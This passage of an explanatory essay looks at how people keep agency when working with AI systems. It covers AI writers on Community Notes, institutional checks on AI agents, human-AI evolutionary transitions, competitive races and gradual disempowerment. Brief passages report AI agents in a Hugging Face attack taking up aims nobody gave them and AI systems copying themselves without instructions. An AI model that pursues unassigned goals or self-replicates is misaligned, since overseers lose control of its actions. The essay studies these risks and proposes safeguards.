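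People also disagree about what it is like to have AI speak for them. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), some participants valued being able to dissent safely through an AI system that hid their identity. Others, including one who said "I would have said it differently", felt they had lost agency because the system changed their tone or delivered their point too late.

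*Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because AI mediators save organisers time but still require participants to read, write and come back. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes a process in which a model writes a policy from an interview with one real person and four mock interviews with AI personas. These methods demand less of participants' attention, but a person who doesn't follow the discussion can't tell when her representative has misunderstood her.

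### How Community Notes lets people decide

Community Notes, on the social network X, already divides this work between AI and people on a large scale. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, other contributors rate them, and an algorithm decides which notes everyone sees. Since September 2025, AI systems have written notes too. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this arrangement, with both people and AI writing notes but only people rating them.

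A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide everything. The algorithm instead looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the formula. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the algorithm models it as

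rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings. Its basic rule is to publish a note whose helpfulness is above 0.4 and whose leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose μ is 0.2, no rater is especially lenient, and raters lean either +0.5 or −0.5. A note with a helpfulness of 0.5 and no leaning gets an average rating of 0.7 from each group. A second note, with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a leaning of 0.6, gets 0.7 from the +0.5 group and 0.1 from the −0.5 group. The +0.5 group likes both notes equally, but only the first note appears, and this would be true even if that group made up 80% of raters.

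In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme, describe further checks that AI writers face.

1. A new AI writer must pass automatic tests on its latest 50 notes. These check that the links work, that the notes aren't abusive, and that they address the post's claims without adding opinions.
2. It then chooses from lists of posts that X compiles mainly from users' requests for notes and signs of doubt.
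3. People rate its notes, which carry a label saying that AI wrote them, under the same formula as everyone else's.
4. Its record sets its daily limit. The "hit rate" is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

Raters therefore influence both the note they are rating and how much each AI system may write. The arrangement has produced many more notes, with the number published each day rising by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), people who had rated every note on a post found the researchers' AI notes more helpful than human ones.

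### Where the rule fails

Most notes submitted to Community Notes never receive a decision. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, examined notes from the seven months to March 2026. The platform had published 18.0% of those written by AI and 8.9% of those written by humans. Most of the rest had too few ratings or were supported by only one political side. Requiring support across political divides prevents a majority from imposing its view, but also lets a determined minority block accurate notes on divisive subjects.

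Raters can exploit this. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings and found that a group of between 5% and 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes it chose to target. When about 12% of raters marked down every note they thought helpful, the algorithm published no helpful notes. It normally removes raters who often disagree with the consensus, but beyond that point the bad raters had shifted the consensus itself. These are simulations, and a real campaign would need many accounts. Purnell counted 1.4 million enrolled participants, but many are inactive, so an attack would need fewer accounts than that number suggests.

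People also have less influence over what gets written. AI produced 7.4% of all notes in Purnell's data. Indicator reported that in the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes that users could see. In June a single system, the Community Writer, accounted for 52%. The Community Notes team built this system, which has to follow the same limits as other AI writers. It runs under several accounts, so counting accounts understates how concentrated the writing is.

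On 42% of posts with a published note, only AI had proposed notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people were content with the AI's note, but it could also mean that the AI proposed one before people had the chance. On posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes X's later test of "collaborative notes", in which a contributor requests a note, AI drafts it, and people rate the draft or suggest changes. People can reject the draft, but they start from the facts the AI chose.

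The Community Writer also deletes its own notes when a model predicts that they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it gives the first few raters more influence than later ones and replaces some of the community's verdicts with predictions. The platform sets the thresholds, limits and lists of posts, and the raters don't vote on them.

### From aligning models to designing institutions

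Rules like these belong to an institution rather than to any one model. Evans and colleagues argue that people working on AI safety should focus more on institutions. They compare the usual way of training a model with human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that this training can work for billions of interacting agents. A courtroom functions because its rules define what a judge, a lawyer and a jury may do, whoever fills those roles, and AI systems could have similarly limited roles.

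The essay also proposes checks and balances, so that no system regulates itself. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could examine the government's risk assessments. Nobody has tested this arrangement. Different language models often make the same mistakes, so an auditor might miss the errors it was meant to catch. People would still have to decide what each auditor looks for.

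Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, turns the general idea into seven principles, using scientific publishing by AI agents as the example.

| Principle | Rule for AI researchers | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Their operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Superficial reviews and collusion |
| Accountable, contestable authority | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal | Power collects among established editors |
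| Separate functions | Journals judge whether a paper is sound apart from whether it is important | The two judgments become hard to coordinate |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and models, and judge before conferring | Agents that look different share the same errors |
| Criticism and correction | Publication is provisional, and replication earns rewards | Pointless or strategic challenges |
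| Human direction | People set priorities and acceptable risks, and agents choose methods | Agents pursue whatever is easiest to measure |
| Learning and adaptation | People compare rules by experiment and revise them | Agents find ways round the new rules |

Most of the support for these principles comes from research on people. Elinor Ostrom showed how communities sustain cooperation through rules on membership, monitoring, penalties and disputes. The case for independent perspectives is based partly on mathematical models in which more communication sometimes leads a group to agree too soon. AI agents may respond differently from people, since an operator can copy or replace an agent with a bad reputation. Törnberg therefore proposes giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, but reports no such experiment. He also runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers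 that applies five of the principles.

The principles may conflict in Community Notes. Human contributors earn the right to write notes by rating other people's. AI writers don't rate notes, yet people rated theirs 1.7 million times in the seven months Purnell studied. Reciprocity would require AI systems to rate notes in return. Purnell suggests something close to this, with clear labels and less weight for AI ratings. That would ease the shortage of raters but give AI systems a share in the decisions that the original proposal reserved for people.

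### Good results and control over goals

Törnberg warns that a collective can become more capable without remaining under human direction. His main example is the attack on Hugging Face, in which the AI agents achieved more by cooperating than they likely would have alone, but also took up aims that nobody had given them. This case is enough to show that good performance doesn't guarantee human control, a point also supported by the earlier example of a country run by a permanent dictator. It doesn't show that the two generally conflict, because OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately and so had no rules for their cooperation.

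A hospital can check who controls the ward's goal by trying to change it. Suppose the committee votes to lower the target from two free beds to one. The committee controls the target if the ward soon stops hurrying discharges on busy days, but not if only the written rule changes and the triage system keeps ranking patients as before. The hospital should test at least one change that makes the ward's usual scores worse, because a system that accepts only changes that improve its scores would otherwise pass.

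### Who may change the infrastructure

Some software changes affect the collective's decisions more than any vote does. Suppose the discharge rule requires an urgency score below 20, and an update lowers every score by two. A patient who would have scored 21 now scores 19 and can go home, although the committee never discussed the change. Changes to shared memory can have the same effect. If the record system starts deleting entries after a month, the triage system may no longer have any record that a patient relapsed after his last discharge.

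Publishing the software helps people notice such changes but doesn't let them prevent any. Anyone can read the code for Community Notes, but the company decides which version runs. To measure how the system performed in June 2026, Miller and colleagues had to suspend updates to the Community Writer's code, its models and the lists of posts for four weeks.

German works councils have a stronger right. Employees can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the ward belonged to a private German company, its triage system would probably need the council's agreement, because it records every nurse's overrides.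 Since 2021 the law has presumed that a council needs an expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer normally pays for the expert.

If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee can impose a decision. It has an equal number of members from each side and a neutral chair, who votes only if the first vote produces no majority. If each side has two members who vote as a bloc, the votes are 2, 2 and 1. Any two of the three make a majority, so the chair has the same voting power as either pair, one third on the Banzhaf index. Neither the council nor the employer can therefore decide alone whether the software is used.

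The right has limits. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg held that a works council had no such say over employees' voluntary use of ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see the data. Most eligible workplaces have no council. The rule on monitoring also wouldn't let the council veto the target of two free beds. Patients have no seat on the council, so staff and managers could agree on a ranking that suits them both and leaves patients waiting longer. A patients' representative would need a separate right to object to changes in the ranking.

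### Who answers when no member decided

No single member of the ward decided on the Thursday discharge. For such cases, Törnberg proposes holding an identifiable person or organisation responsible for each AI agent, with records of what the agent did and which model it used. Punishing the agent would achieve little if its operator could replace it with a copy.

An AI system's operator should be identifiable to the other participants, not only to the platform. Each AI writer on Community Notes needs an account with a verified email address and phone number, so X can contact its operator. But Indicator describes the leading bots as anonymous, and a reader who objects to a false note may not know who operates the bot that wrote it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, X can't see how developers build their bots, so it may be unable to explain a bot's mistake. The Community Writer is an exception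 because its code and prompts are public.

In the ward example, the hospital should answer to the patient for the discharge, much as employers generally answer for what their staff do at work. It should also name in advance a person responsible for each rule. The manager who approved the four-entry rule would then have to explain why nobody looked at the four entries together, and would need the authority to change the rule. If a faulty update caused the discharge, the hospital can pursue the supplier afterwards, but the patient shouldn't have to find out which of them was at fault before anyone answers to him.

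## How dependence and selection change a collective over time

Suppose the hospital sets up the ward well at the start, so that the nurse can see the reasons behind the triage system's rankings and overrule it without penalty, and the committee can change the ward's targets. Five years later, the hospital has cut two nursing posts because the system does most of their work, and only the oldest staff have ever ranked patients without it. The rules haven't changed, and the nurse may still overrule the system, but she has less agency because she now has twice as many patients and no colleague to ask for a second opinion.

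This can happen through growing dependence or through selection. If hospitals that cut nursing posts grow faster than those that keep them, more and more patients will end up on wards like this one, even if no hospital changes its policy. Biologists have long studied a process that combines dependence and selection.

### When parts can no longer live alone

In a major evolutionary transition in individuality, units that used to reproduce independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and solitary insects formed colonies with a queen. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) distinguishes fraternal transitions, in which relatives stay together, from egalitarian ones, in which unrelated partners join. A person and an AI system would be unrelated partners, so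 the closest precedent is the origin of complex cells.

More than a billion years ago, an archaeon and a bacterium, two kinds of microbe, began living together. The archaeon gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. They lost most of their genes, so they can no longer live or reproduce alone. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* explains that losing genes, or passing them to the host, was necessary to stop the bacterium from cheating its partner. In return, mitochondria got shelter, supplies and a place in nearly every animal, plant and fungus, and few bacteria have left more descendants.

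Rainey describes an experiment in which his colleagues' rule for selecting whole groups of bacteria mattered more than which cells grew faster. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. Every 48 hours they discarded half the wells and started two new ones from each of the rest. When they chose the surviving wells at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells with the most even mixture, both strains survived.

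### Could people and AI become one individual?

In 2025 Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg asked whether people and AI could go through such a transition. They imagine a future in which people handle reproduction and supply energy while AI handles information, as the nucleus does in a cell. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see: AI already influences people's choice of partners and their access to jobs and education, people and AI shape each other in a feedback loop, and people increasingly rely on AI to remember and decide.

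Hochberg says that if humans and AI became a new kind of evolutionary individual, the change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". He points out that in past transitions the parts lost some autonomy, but the resulting forms of life were more complex and stable. A nurse who lost her autonomy might still find little comfort in the stability of the collective. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that the two biologists want people to keep their agency by steering the process.

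People made AI, unlike the ancient bacterium. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces a new component itself and that component becomes part of what parents pass on to their offspring. Most of what lineages produce, such as tools and languages, influences their evolution without creating a new individual. But transmissible cancers show that something made inside an organism can start its own lineage. One such tumour began in the cells of a single dog and has since spread from dog to dog, evolving over many generations.

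For people and AI to form a new evolutionary individual, three conditions must hold for the composite, meaning the people and the AI taken together:

- **Variation:** composites differ in ways that affect their success.
- **Reproduction:** composites produce new composites.
- **Inheritance:** new composites resemble the ones they came from.

Rainey considers three routes.

| Route | How it works | Does it meet the conditions? |
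|---|---|---|
| Lasting infrastructure | Developers keep updating AI systems that many people rely on, but the systems don't reproduce. | No. It changes which people do well, but the composite has no offspring. |
| AI lineages | AI systems copy themselves with variations and form lasting partnerships with people. | Yes, if people and AI become reliably coupled. |
| Inherited AI | Each child receives an AI system derived from its parents' systems. | Yes, as long as parents reliably pass the systems on. |

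Today's language models fit the first row. Rainey thinks inherited AI is the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, and the transition would not require any change to human genes. A law that made parents copy the contents of their devices to their children's devices would be enough. But ordinary software updates would work against it, because much of the inherited variation would disappear if a supplier replaced every family's assistant with the same new model.

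Businesses compete but don't normally reproduce. Suppose, though, that a hospital chain stored its discharge rules, staff training and past decisions in one AI system, and opened each new hospital by installing a copy and hiring people to work with it. Each new hospital would resemble its parent, and chains whose copies did well would open more of them. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* predicts that such businesses would select, train and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. People could then become essential but subordinate, like mitochondria in a cell, despite having invented the AI.

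This is a warning about what could happen under certain conditions. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper does not predict a transition.

### Where the analogy fails

Firms and states seldom meet the three conditions. In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) follows the biologist Daniel McShea in distinguishing three ways to succeed under selection: outlasting rivals, outgrowing them, or leaving more offspring. Only reproduction makes the many varied copies that selection needs to build complex adaptations, and societies mostly last and grow. People also learn from many others, so a practice rarely comes from a single source. A hospital might copy its rota from one competitor and its discharge rules from another without being the offspring of either.

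*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that lower-level units repeatedly become simpler in major transitions, but McShea finds little evidence that this has happened to people. Unlike the specialisation of a cell's parts, human specialisation is mostly behavioural and mostly reversible. A nurse who has relied on triage software can relearn the work at a hospital without it, whereas a mitochondrion can't regain the abilities it has lost.

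A more complex society also doesn't have to control its members more tightly. Nejad Kourki cites David Graeber and David Wengrow, who argue that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, managed without the same degree of top-down control.

People can also change the rules of selection, as the researchers did with the bacteria. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that people already control the selection of AI because they decide which systems to develop and copy, as they do with domesticated animals. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. Boudry points out that people also bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding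 genetics.

Still, both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable thresholds for deciding when a system's ability to evolve calls for special controls.

Domestication is only partly reassuring for the nurse, because the breeders in her case are software suppliers and hospital managers, who may select for fast discharges. A triage system could do exactly what they wanted and still leave her with no decisions to make.

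In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a reply to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) adds that a composite could become an evolutionary individual without becoming a single thinker. Shi describes five levels of integration. At the lowest, a person can stop using the AI without changing how she thinks. At the highest, she and the AI jointly maintain and revise a shared understanding of events, which nobody has yet shown to happen. The ward is somewhere in between, since its staff and software respond to each other through a shared record. If Shi is right, selection could make people part of a whole that none of its members understands.

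### A race in which nobody changes policy

Growth alone can change what most patients experience, even if no firm ever reproduces. Suppose two companies, Careful and Swift, plan discharges for hospitals, and each starts with half the market. At Careful a nurse reviews every plan, and the company grows 10% a round. Swift skips the review and grows 20%. After n rounds,

Swift's share = 1.2ⁿ ÷ (1.2ⁿ + 1.1ⁿ)

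| Rounds | Swift's share, no rule | Swift's share, both must review | Swift's share, each pays for its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 70% | 50% | 48% |
| 20 | 85% | 50% | 45% |
| 30 | 93% | 50% | 43% |

With no rule, the share of plans that a nurse reviews falls from 50% to 15% in 20 rounds, even though neither company changes its policy. In practice the share might fall faster, because Careful would be tempted to drop the review before it lost most of its customers.

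If a common rule makes both companies review every plan, both grow 10% and their shares stay equal. If the rule takes effect only after 20 rounds, nurses will again review every plan, but Swift will keep its 85% of the market. The rule would also leave the two companies together 41% smaller after ten rounds than they would be without it, and some patients might wait longer for a plan.

The last column shows growth if the companies pay for the harm their mistakes cause. These payments cut Swift's growth by 12 percentage points to 8%, and Careful's by one point to 9%. Skipping the review is no longer an advantage once the difference in error costs exceeds the ten points of growth it adds. Charging for harm leaves Swift free to find a cheaper way to prevent mistakes, but somebody has to detect the mistakes and trace them back to the company.

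Rare disasters are harder to deal with this way. Suppose Swift, instead of making regular payments, has a one-in-twenty chance each round of an accident that destroys 90% of its business. In the long run it would typically grow about 7% a round, more slowly than Careful. But it has a 60% chance of getting through the first ten rounds without an accident. If it does, it will have 70% of the market and look like the better-run company. The tests that worry Müller and colleagues have the same weakness, because a short record without failures gives little information about rare ones.

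The growth rates are invented, and the model assumes that customers don't care about the review. If hospitals valued it enough to raise Careful's growth to 20%, Careful would keep its half of the market without any rule. Selection can preserve participants' agency, but only when that agency helps an organisation survive or grow.

### When institutions need people less

A common rule needs somebody with the power and the will to impose it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken both. Institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's labour, consent and spending. As AI replaces people, institutions have less reason to serve them, even if no AI system seeks power.

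Companies pay people because they need workers, and workers influence what companies produce by spending their wages. If AI does most of the work and wages shrink, companies have more reason to serve whoever still has money. One objection is that earlier automation created new jobs. Another is that people would still own the companies and could share the profits, just as pensioners today spend money without working. But many people own few shares, and pensions depend partly on the law, so sharing the profits widely would depend heavily on the state.

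In the Procter & Gamble experiment, one person with AI did about as well as a pair without it, which suggests why employers might want fewer people. But the experiment didn't measure jobs or wages, so it doesn't show how often employers replace people.

**Culture.** Until recently, a story or an idea could spread only if people were willing to repeat it. AI systems can now write and circulate material with little human help. People can still choose what to read, and many may prefer work by other people. On Community Notes, people still decide which AI-written notes appear, but only because the platform gave them that power. The platform could take it away, so the example supports both the worry that culture may come to depend less on people and the objection that people still choose what spreads.

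Governments depend on citizens for taxes, and on officials and soldiers to carry out orders. A government that could get its revenue and workforce from machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens. But governments also look after children and people too ill to work, partly because of laws and moral convictions. Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison, since their governments can rely less on taxing citizens. Some are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change if they are in place beforehand.

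Governments still act on workers' behalf against software, as Dutch regulators did when they fined Uber in August 2026. But governments still need those workers, so such cases can't show how they would act if they no longer needed them.

Losses in one area could worsen losses in the others, since wealth buys political influence and the media shape how people vote. Loyal AI assistants could help a great deal by warning people early and helping them organise, but a warning alone wouldn't stop the race. Even if everyone at Careful and Swift disliked where the market was heading, Careful would still lose customers if it alone kept the review.

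Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. This claim is the hardest part of their argument to test, because it depends on whether people would act while institutions still needed them.

### Keeping the process open to change

The race suggests that safeguards are more likely to last without a common rule if they slow growth only slightly. If a safeguard lowers a company's growth by one percentage point, to 19% a round while its rival grows 20%, the company still has 46% of the market after 20 rounds. If the safeguard lowers growth by ten points, the company has only 15%. A hospital can try safeguards with a small effect on growth by itself, but those with a large effect probably need a rule that binds its competitors too.

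The triage system's authority could lapse every two years unless staff and patients' representatives voted to renew it. Managers would then have to justify keeping the system, rather than the nurse having to argue for stopping it, as under an open-ended contract. Before each vote, the hospital should list everything the system has started doing since the last one.

**Fallback capacity.** A staff vote against renewing the system means little if the ward can't run without it. Suppose a night without the system needs six nurses and the hospital can call on only four. The hospital then couldn't safely carry out the staff's decision. It could keep two more nurses on call and run one ordinary shift a month without the system, partly to keep skills from fading. The extra nurses would cost money every month, so competition could easily lead the hospital to cut back on this safeguard.

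**Limits on lock-in.** The hospital could make it easier to change suppliers by insisting on short contracts and on records that another supplier's software can read. Shi recommends keeping storage, inference and authorisation separate. This would let the hospital replace the software that ranks patients without losing their records or changing who approves discharges. Staff should also be able to correct the records, because an old error can influence later decisions.

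A hospital chain that copied its AI system into new hospitals could let the staff at each one rewrite the rules they work under. The new hospitals would then resemble their parent less, which would weaken inheritance in Rainey's sense. Letting staff rewrite the rules would also stop a bad rule from spreading unchanged to every hospital.

**Repeated measurement.** Each year the hospital could check whether nurses can explain a sample of rankings, whether their overrides take effect, whether committee votes change what the ward does, and how well the staff manage without the system. It should compare the results with the first year's as well as the previous year's, because a 5% fall may look like chance in any single year, but ten in a row amount to a loss of about 40%.

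Someone other than the supplier should do the measuring, and the hospital should decide in advance how it will respond to the results. For example, a fall of 15% from the first year's level could trigger an early vote on renewal. If the scores rise, the hospital has a reason to let the system take on more, starting with tasks the staff could easily take back.
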